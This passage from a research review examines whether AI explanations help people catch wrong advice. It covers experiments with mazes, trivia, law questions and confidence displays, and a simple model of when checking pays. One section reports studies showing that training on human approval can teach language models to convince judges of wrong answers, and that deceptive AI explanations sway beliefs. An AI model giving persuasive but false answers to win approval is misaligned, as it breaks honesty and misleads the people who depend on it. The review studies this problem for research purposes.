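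In October 2026, the same researchers published a larger analysis limited to generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, though, the gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002).

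This finding is more favorable to explanations than the 2024 result, but it doesn't count against the persuasion view. The researchers report the link only for gains over people working alone, and people would make such gains if explanations led them to agree more often with an AI that is better than they are. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The researchers also call the analysis exploratory and warn that studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

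### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. When raters have too little time or knowledge to find the errors, they also reward wrong answers that look right. Training can then make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, even if nobody intends this.

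Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about a long text or solved a programming problem. After training on human feedback, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks, and the judges accepted more wrong answers.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* attributes many of language models' false statements to training and testing that reward confident guesses over admitting uncertainty. It also describes a study of GPT-4's advice on which brain scan to order, in which detailed, fluent reasons led people to defer to the model even when its recommendation was wrong. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations by language models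 changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. These findings show that models can give persuasive reasons for false answers, but they don't measure how much approval training adds to the problem in current models.

Extreme persuasion failed in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, but that is only mildly reassuring. They told a model to sound persuasive, and it produced exaggerated prose. Training a model on raters' approval could instead favour whatever they find convincing, including a calm, neutral tone.

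### When more agreement is reasonable

Defenders of explanations can reply that people should accept more advice from an AI that is usually right. On yes-or-no questions, if the AI is right 84% of the time and an explanation raises agreement with both right and wrong advice by ten percentage points, accuracy rises by 8.4 − 1.6 = 6.8 points. People who can't judge the individual case would be right to let the explanation sway them. A sensible explanation may even be fair evidence that a system is competent, if incompetent systems seldom produce one.

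Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that explanations mislead people. For example, people might accept 95% of an AI's right advice and 42% of its wrong advice, and make the correct decision 89% of the time. If an explanation raised those acceptance rates to 97% and 53%, accuracy would still be 89%, and people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) would still be about 1.8. They would only have gone from slightly too cautious to slightly too trusting. Bansal and colleagues' results on beer reviews could reflect such a shift.

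To test this view, a study must measure whether explanations change how well people tell right advice from wrong advice. It must therefore include wrong advice and compare how people respond to the same advice with and without an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes one way to do this, by revealing the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision.

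Steyvers and colleagues' length experiment meets this standard and gives the persuasion view its best support. It directly measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, and found that longer explanations raised their confidence but not this ability. Marusich and colleagues' results also support the view, and suggest that explanations may even reduce this ability, but they come from an unplanned analysis. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which also meets the standard, people given explanations did worse on wrong advice in two tasks and better in the third.

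A rise or fall in average accuracy isn't enough to test the view that explanations persuade people whether or not they are right. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews and found that all three types of explanation improved people's decisions. That is a real benefit, but it could have come from people being more willing to follow a good AI.

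Some evidence that meets the standard goes against the persuasion view. Heat maps clearly improved discrimination among Senoner and colleagues' factory workers, though not among their radiologists, and the AI made few mistakes in either experiment. Genc and colleagues' readers seem to have resisted some wrong advice because the reasons given for it were plainly bad, which they would not have done if they had ignored the content. A factory worker can see whether a highlighted component is missing, and a lay reader can see that "left" is not a sign of disease, but most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants had no comparable way to check a paragraph of physics.

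## The view that people check an explanation only when checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance often happens because people weigh the time and thought that checking takes against what they could gain by it, not necessarily consciously, and accept the advice when checking doesn't seem worth it. Most readers could check a paragraph of physics in an afternoon with a textbook, but understandably few would do that to answer one question in an online experiment. Similarly, someone might send an automatic reply to a friend without the second look they would give one to their boss.

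If people check an explanation only when checking is worth the effort, an explanation will reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because they saved people too little effort. In one experiment, people judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI explained its answer by listing the ingredients. Working through the list took about as much effort as judging the meal directly.

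### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account with mazes, which they could make harder without requiring any special knowledge. People recruited online chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

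The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Half of the 340 participants saw highlighted paths, and the other half saw only the suggested exit. Without highlights, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Highlights reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50) but made no measurable difference in easy ones, where people could find the exit without help.

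The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but did not find a clear one. On the scale of their statistical model, where zero means no difference, the estimated reduction was 1.74 in hard mazes (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 in medium mazes (−0.31 to 2.08). The intervals overlap so much that highlights may have helped about equally in both.

Next, the researchers made the explanation harder to use by giving another 170 people the path in words ("left, up, right, up..."), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with highlights did, and about as many as people with no explanation. This counts against the persuasion view, since merely having an explanation did not make people more accepting. But a list of directions lacks the fluency that is supposed to make a written rationale persuasive.

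Two small groups got explanations that made errors more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For 15 others, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Each of these 15 saw only three wrong suggestions, so the result is based on 45 decisions. The blue line also came close to telling people directly that the suggestion was wrong. A real system that could detect where its reasoning failed could usually correct the answer instead.

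People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers earned more money. In an experiment with 114 people, a correct answer in a hard maze earned one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Highlights again reduced overreliance in this experiment.

Finally, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for a maze that also had an explanation. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each choice, to find how many credits people would give up for an explanation. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits (just under two cents) more for highlighted paths than for written ones. They also gave up about 17 credits more for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in easy ones.

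These experiments are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance, because the researchers varied each one deliberately and behaviour mostly changed as predicted. But the choice of mazes favours the account. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, and stopped two experiments early because highlighting the answer had no large effect. They suggest that even the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was easy to skim. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. In the maze task, every wrong explanation was also certain to contain a visible error, while a hospital's heat map or a chatbot's rationale may be wrong without containing one.

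### Explanations that let people verify the advice

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can help a person and an AI together do better than either could alone, but only if it helps the person verify the AI's advice. For example, finding a path through a large maze takes a long search, but checking a highlighted path takes only as long as following it. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in mathematics, whose solutions seem very hard to find but are quick to check.

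Their everyday example is the question of where Albert Einstein was born. If the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says so, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. Highlighting helps much less in deciding whether a film review is positive. An AI might call a review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer later calls the film terrible. The highlighted words are positive, so the reader can't detect the error without reading the rest.

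Whether an explanation lets people verify an answer can also depend on the exact question. When the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is not enough to verify the answer, because another exit may be closer. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. A highlighted path that crosses a wall also does not rule out other paths, so a person who spots the error still has to solve the maze from scratch.

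For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. A rationale that the AI made up after choosing its answer can still help if the reader can confirm that it proves the answer, but a faithful list of a large model's weights would be almost useless.

They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's advice. In the five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people and AI together also outperformed either alone when the AI gave only its advice and its confidence.

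That pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and one of the five successes is the maze study itself. The factory workers' success with heat maps fits their account, but the complementary performance that Chen and colleagues found with similar examples fits it less well, since people can't verify someone's profession from two similar biographies. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes help by exposing an obvious flaw in the AI's reasoning, but they expect this to be rare.

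The Einstein question also closely resembles the Wikipedia task on which Vasconcelos and colleagues found no large effect. In that task, a reader can verify the answer by reading a highlighted sentence, but also by quickly skimming the passage. An explanation that allows verification will therefore change little unless verifying the answer takes less effort with it than without it.

### A simple model of checking

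These arguments fit into one inequality. Checking pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

where p is the chance, as the person sees it, that the advice is right, d is the chance that checking will catch an error, L is the loss from an error and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose someone believes the advice is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9), would catch half of all errors by checking (d = 0.5), and would lose ten minutes to each error they missed (L = 10 minutes). By their estimate, checking saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 minutes, so they should check only if checking takes less than half a minute.

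The three views described so far differ mainly in which of these quantities an explanation would change. The table starts from the same example, with the assumption that a check takes 40 seconds without an explanation.

| | p | d | A check is worth | A check takes | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | No |
| Explanation makes errors easier to notice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 48 seconds | 40 seconds | Yes |
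| Explanation makes checking quicker | 0.9 | 0.5 | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | Yes |
| Explanation only makes the advice more convincing | 0.95 | 0.5 | 15 seconds | 40 seconds | No |

People who build explanation methods mostly hope to raise d. Vasconcelos and colleagues emphasise lowering c, though their blue line probably also raised d. On the persuasion view, explanations mainly raise p. In the table, a convincing explanation makes no difference because the person wasn't going to check anyway. But it would stop someone from making a 20-second check that was worth making before. Skipping that check is a mistake only if the advice is no more likely to be right than it was. One explanation can also make checking more worthwhile in one way and less in another. For example, a long rationale may contain the clue to an error but take a minute to read.

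Cognitive forcing fits in too, since Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it works by making it more effortful to accept advice without thinking.

Under this model, the rate of overreliance can also be a poor measure of how well people are doing. If p rises to 0.99, a check is worth only three seconds, and a sensible person will usually stop checking. Someone who used to check everything and catch half the errors would then accept all wrong advice instead of half of it, but would make one error in 100 decisions instead of five. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, not by how each decision turned out.

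A perfectly rational person would have little use for most explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* notes that an explanation derived from the case and the AI's advice can't change such a person's decision once they have taken in both. Such explanations can help real people only because real people have limited time, attention and skill. This doesn't apply to explanations that add new facts, such as similar cases with their true diagnoses.

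### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is that checking can lead people to reject right advice. Suppose checking makes the person in the example reject 5% of right advice, and each such mistake also loses ten minutes. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 minutes, so the check is worth only three seconds instead of 30. Because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice here, rejecting even a small share of the right advice can make checking pointless.

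A person who catches an error still has to redo the task, which takes time, and the new answer may also be wrong. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) account for both in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. If redoing the task takes three minutes and succeeds 80% of the time, catching an error saves 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 minutes, so the check is worth 15 seconds.

Huang and colleagues also distinguish the worker's losses from the employer's. An error might lose the worker ten minutes but the employer two hours. The original check would then be worth half a minute to the worker and six minutes to the employer, so a worker who sensibly skips it leaves the employer worse off. They also show that behaviour can change abruptly. In the example, if a check takes 30 seconds, a worker should make it if they would catch 51% of errors but not if they would catch 49%.

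*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can trust, verify or ignore an AI's answer. In this model, verifying is worth the effort only at intermediate levels of reliability, because readers do better to trust an AI that is almost always right and ignore one that is almost always wrong. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) adds the influence of other people, and finds that checking can disappear from a group as its members copy one another.

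An older model leaves out checking altogether and asks when people should do the task themselves. In Bansal, Nushi and colleagues' *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), a person should accept the AI's advice if its chance of being right is at least

a − λ / (1 + β)

where a is the person's own chance of being right, λ is the cost of doing the task, β is the penalty for a mistake and a correct answer earns one point. Someone who never makes mistakes (a = 1), but for whom doing the task costs half a point and a mistake costs one, should accept any advice that is at least 75% likely to be right. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, point out what follows from this. Even people who know exactly how accurate they and the AI are may reasonably follow an AI that is less accurate than they are.

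### Do people judge the costs and benefits well?

People broadly say that they check AI output when checking is worth the effort. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check.

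One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described weighing several things at once. They were more likely to check an answer if an error would matter more, if the answer seemed illogical, or if they knew too little to judge it themselves. The first two correspond to a high L and a low p. The third makes sense only if the person can look the answer up, because d would be low if they had to rely on their own knowledge.

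People can check a sensible number of answers overall without choosing the ones most likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared how often people checked a language model's right and wrong answers. Without any display of uncertainty, there was no significant difference. When the model's uncertainty about its whole answer was displayed, people reported searching the internet to check 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. So they did respond to the chance of an error when they were shown information about it, but they were poor at judging it from the answer alone.

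People may also check least where errors are most common. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, participants' self-rated ability to verify AI output fell from 86.4% on simple problems to 68.2% on difficult ones. The model can explain less checking on hard problems, because they lower d and raise c. But they also usually lower p, which is a reason to check more. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on AI for harder tasks even when the AI was less accurate at them.

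*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school exam questions, comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who always knew whether the AI or the person was more likely to be right. Participants followed the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of their shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. However, the ideal decision-maker spends no effort, so some of what the reanalysis counts as a loss may come from participants reasonably saving time.

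Paying people to think for themselves can make them rely less on an AI without making them more accurate. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to identify distorted images, either by accepting the AI's answer or by choosing their own. With ordinary pay, participants accepted the AI's answer without trying the task in 50.5% of cases. A bonus for every correct answer they chose themselves cut this to 13.0%, but their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Accuracy rose, to 65.3%, only when the bonus was limited to images on which the AI's confidence was low. Pay strongly affected effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect.

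### When checking is cheap and people still don't do it

The clearest evidence against this view would be people failing to check an explanation even when checking is easy and well rewarded, but researchers rarely look for this directly. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors and found that nearly all measured reliance, but few measured whether people had checked anything. The maze experiments likewise recorded which exit people chose, but not whether they had followed the path.

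A 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues may be a counterexample. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), the study found that people may follow AI advice that contradicts clear evidence, even when doing so harms them and others. If the evidence was already in front of them, checking should have taken little effort. A defender of the effort account could reply that these people were so confident in the AI that even an easy check seemed pointless. But that reply could explain almost any failure to check, unless researchers also measure how likely people thought the advice was to be right. Experiments that plant wrong advice and pay people to catch it would be a fairer test if they included this measure.

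Effort explains even less when people have already looked at the explanation and rejected it, as some of Chen and colleagues' participants did before they switched to wrong advice. By then they had done most of the work of checking. They may have reasoned, correctly, that a bad explanation doesn't prove the advice wrong, but they still gave up a right answer they had reached on their own.

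## The view that uncertainty and evidence help more than explanations

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer to each of 12 trivia questions was correct, and got a usable paragraph of reasons every time. If a model can argue for any answer, its argument tells a reader little about whether the answer is right.

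People who hold this view would replace the explanation with either an estimate of how likely the advice is to be right, such as a confidence percentage, or the material behind the advice, such as a web page, a document or a calculation. In the inequality for checking, a good confidence figure lowers p for the answers most likely to be wrong, so people know where to focus their effort. Good material makes checking easier and more likely to catch errors.

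Such material is still an explanation in the broad sense, because the system shows it to justify the advice. But a web page usually existed before the AI gave its answer, so nobody wrote the page to support that answer, and the page may contradict it.

### When a confidence figure helps

A confidence figure can be accurate without helping a person decide which answers to accept. Suppose two AI systems each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a person working alone gets 60% right. The first system shows 70% confidence on every answer, so the person can't choose between them and does best by accepting them all, which gives 70 right answers. The second system shows 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right. If the person accepts the first 60 and uses their own judgement for the rest, they can expect 54 + 24 = 78 right answers.

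*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) distinguishes two properties of an AI's confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Both systems are calibrated in this sense. Only the second has *metacognitive sensitivity*, which means its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A developer can correct overconfidence afterwards by rescaling the confidence figures, but this leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't improve sensitivity.

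Li and Steyvers also work out how accurate a person could be by using the figures perfectly. If the person is right with probability h and the AI with probability p, then

accuracy = h × [p × Φ(r) + (1 − p) × Φ(r + s)] + p × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(p)] / s − s/2

Here s is the gap between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Logit(x) is ln[x / (1 − x)], and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The person should accept the AI's answer when the AI's confidence makes that answer more likely to be right than their own. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers with confidence below this threshold, and Φ(r + s) is the share of its wrong answers below it. The first half of the formula covers questions on which the person keeps their own answer, and the second half covers the right advice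 they accept.

To test the idea, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and picked the most common of four colours. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. Each person did this 100 times and learned the right answer after every round. Sensitivity in the table is the AUC of the AI's confidence instead of people's, where 0.5 is chance. The last column shows the formula's result for someone who is right 55% of the time without the AI, the average in the experiment.

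| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity (AUC) | People alone | People with the AI | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

When AI accuracy was fixed at 66%, people did better the more sensitive the AI's confidence was. The AI in the last row was less accurate than the others and no more accurate than the people it advised, but it helped them significantly more than the first three AIs did.

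However, an AUC of 0.99 is far above the 0.75 to 0.78 that language models' own probabilities reached in Steyvers and colleagues' study. In the dot task, people were only two points more accurate with an AI whose AUC was 0.76 than with one whose confidence was meaningless. The participants also had constant feedback, which gave them a chance to learn how reliable the confidence figures were. Sensitivity makes no difference to people who know almost nothing about the subject, since they should accept every answer anyway.

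### Putting doubt into words

A display can colour the figures that a model is less sure of, but chatbots express doubt in words more often than in percentages. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment by the group that ran the trivia study. In it, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. One of these groups saw no hedges, another saw half of the answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and the third saw half of them hedged impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

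People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw none. An exploratory analysis linked the gain in accuracy to less overreliance, though people still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that could be due to chance.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge was as likely to come before a right answer as a wrong one, and the gain can't have come from hedges pointing people to the AI's mistakes. More probably, the hedges made people warier in general, which helped because the AI was no more accurate than chance and people could easily search for other sources. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same hedges might well have led people to give fewer correct answers. A model's own hedges could help more than random ones, but only if the model hedges more when it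 is wrong. Kim and colleagues cite two studies in which language models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly.

### Sources compared with written explanations

The trivia experiment directly compared explanations with sources. Its 308 participants each answered eight questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. The AI gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly.

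The first two rows of the table come from the experiment. The other two are calculated with the team accuracy formula, and the last also depends on the assumption that people would behave the same way with a better AI.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
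| Accuracy with an AI right half the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy with an AI right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as the persuasion view predicts. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But by these figures, sources alone beat explanations alone only when the AI is right less than about three-quarters of the time. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones in every condition. With no help, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the questions had surprising answers. With sources, they accepted right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones.

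Participants clicked on a link in only 22 to 28% of cases. Those who clicked could still account for all of a ten-point fall in agreement with wrong answers if a little over a third of them changed their answer. Some did, since 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when it conflicted with the linked pages.

Other people seem to have responded to the links without opening them. Links raised people's confidence in their final answers even when the AI was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, and 29 people wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. That rule would not catch wrong answers from a chatbot that invents its references or misreports what they contain, and *When Should I Trust This?* notes that chatbots do both. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer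 little support. The links in the trivia experiment were a favourable case because they were all genuine and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information.

Explanations also sometimes revealed that an answer was wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. This is encouraging for people who build explanation methods, but the result comes from only three questions, and the researchers did not deliberately vary whether explanations contradicted themselves.

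### Evidence on the same page

People look at evidence much more when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people consider eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. With one click, participants could open two documents the model had used. They could use the model's verdict or choose to do more research. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's certainty, and a third saw neither.

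Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Explanations seemed to replace some of this reading, since 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% of people who had one. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of decisions, and those with a written explanation said they had used it in about 60%. Participants accepted 73.4% of right verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation measurably changed either rate.

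Everyone in this experiment had the documents, so it can't show how much they helped. But an early version of the task is suggestive. When the researchers asked people to judge the claims themselves, they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question to draw attention back to it. (The figures on trust questionnaires and behaviour in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* come from the same 208 people, so the two works count as one experiment.)

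Evidence and confidence figures also seemed to persuade people for bad reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics. High certainty was as common on wrong verdicts as on right ones, so the figures had no sensitivity in Li and Steyvers's terms. People still used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty, compared with 46.5% of those with low certainty.

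When an answer is a number, the evidence for it can be a calculation. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop and links each figure to the steps that produced it. In their second experiment, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten statements, four of them false, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One false statement was that email brought in 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation had not been restricted to that age group.

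| Average rating | Statement only | With program code | With cited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| False statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The cited steps look very effective, but the display also marked false figures in red and highlighted the mistake. Like the blue line in the maze experiments, this came close to revealing that the answer was wrong. The result for program code is more informative because nothing in the code was marked. Showing the code still significantly lowered the ratings of false statements, so some people must have found errors in it themselves. Law and colleagues asked only how accurate the statements seemed, and they caution that people may not make better decisions as a result.

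### Evidence about the case and information about the AI

Explanations may work better when they point to evidence the reader already has. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded quiz matches in which 23 experienced players competed in teams that each had two AI teammates. On some questions, a team answered first, then saw each AI's answer, confidence figure and short explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the advice and 81.7% afterwards.

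Teams switched from a wrong answer to a right one 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Confidence figures were much less useful. Players gave them as the reason for only 2.2% of decisions, and those decisions were right 52.3% of the time. Sixteen AI systems had produced the figures in different ways, so a higher figure didn't necessarily mean an answer was more likely to be right. In one match, one system gave a wrong answer (carbon) with 93% confidence, while another gave the right answer (nitrogen) to the same question with 87%.

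The players chose advice partly on appearance. How well an explanation showed understanding of the question was a good predictor of whether the AI was right, but the presence of quotations was a better predictor of which answer players chose. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both. However, the explanations were not assigned at random. Clear clues in a question may make it easier both for the AI to explain its answer and for people to recognise the right one.

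Information about how an AI reached its verdict can look like evidence without adding any. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of them saw only its overall verdict. The others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. The AI was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more.

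The two verdicts came from the same model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation, but people still treated it as a reason to follow the advice. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed neither figure by more than one percentage point.

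Half of the participants also saw written explanations, which had a small benefit, but not because people caught more errors. The researchers suggest that neither addition helped people judge the advice because both described the AI's reasoning without offering new evidence about the car. The most accurate group, which had both additions, made 66.9% of decisions correctly, but would have reached 75% by accepting every AI verdict.

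### A test on visual puzzles and law-exam questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compares written explanations with probabilities in three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students had to find the missing picture in a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer, and 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

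The other two experiments gave each kind of support to a separate group of 20 students. Everyone answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. The second experiment used the same kind of puzzle, and the third used logic questions from the LSAT. Each puzzle had eight possible answers and each LSAT question had four, so a student could reject wrong advice and still answer incorrectly. The 57.0% in the table comes from the team accuracy formula.

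| | Agreement with right advice | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
| AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| **Law-exam questions** | | | |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

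On the visual puzzles, students with probabilities recovered from more than twice as many errors as students with written explanations. This is limited evidence for showing uncertainty, because each group faced only 80 pieces of wrong advice in total and the difference in recovery across the four kinds of support narrowly missed significance (p = .055). Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups either, although all of them did far better than students who worked alone (24.6%).

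The comparison was also uneven because the written explanations and the answers they supported came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a smaller model built for this kind of puzzle. The researchers chose different puzzles for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so students with probabilities may simply have seen mistakes that were easier to correct.

The probabilities seem to have contained more information than students used. The researchers applied a simple rule to the answers of the group that saw the probabilities. The rule accepts the AI's answer if its probability is more than ten percentage points above the runner-up's, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the students did. The researchers calculated this from the students' existing answers, without running a new experiment.

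On the law questions, students did significantly better with written explanations than with any other kind of support. Their accuracy was 72.5%, which matches the team accuracy formula (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5), and this was the only kind of support with which they beat the AI's own 60%. Both agreement with right advice and error recovery rose, whereas merely persuasive explanations would have raised agreement and lowered recovery. The rise in recovery is less certain than the rise in accuracy, because the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for both, which suggests a copying error.

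Probabilities did poorly on the law questions, but the test was weak because the figures came from asking ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each option, and it often gave very high figures for wrong answers. Confidence like that has little sensitivity, so Li and Steyvers would not expect it to help. Still, a chatbot's stated confidence is often the only figure an ordinary user can get.

The success of the written explanations is harder to reconcile with this view. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations made people worse at handling wrong advice on similar law questions, and the expert-written explanations here came from their experiment. The AI-written ones may have worked better because the prompt asked for a sentence or two about every option, which would let readers compare the case for each. The researchers also point out that both the questions and the explanations were in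 words, whereas students had to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. A law question also contains everything needed to solve it, so readers can check each step of the argument against the text, as the quiz players could check an explanation against the clues.

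## What happens when the explanation is wrong

When a reader finds a mistake in an explanation, the advice may still be right, as with the software that recognised pneumonia but pointed to the wrong lung. If the advice is wrong too, the mistake is a useful warning. Few researchers have varied the advice and the explanation separately, which is necessary to see how people handle each case.

### Identifying birds with faulty explanations

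*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of wrong explanations from explainable AI (XAI) using photographs of birds. Each of the 136 participants saw 12 photographs. For each one, they named the species, saw the AI's answer and an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and half of the explanations in each group were wrong, so every participant saw each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong explanation three times.

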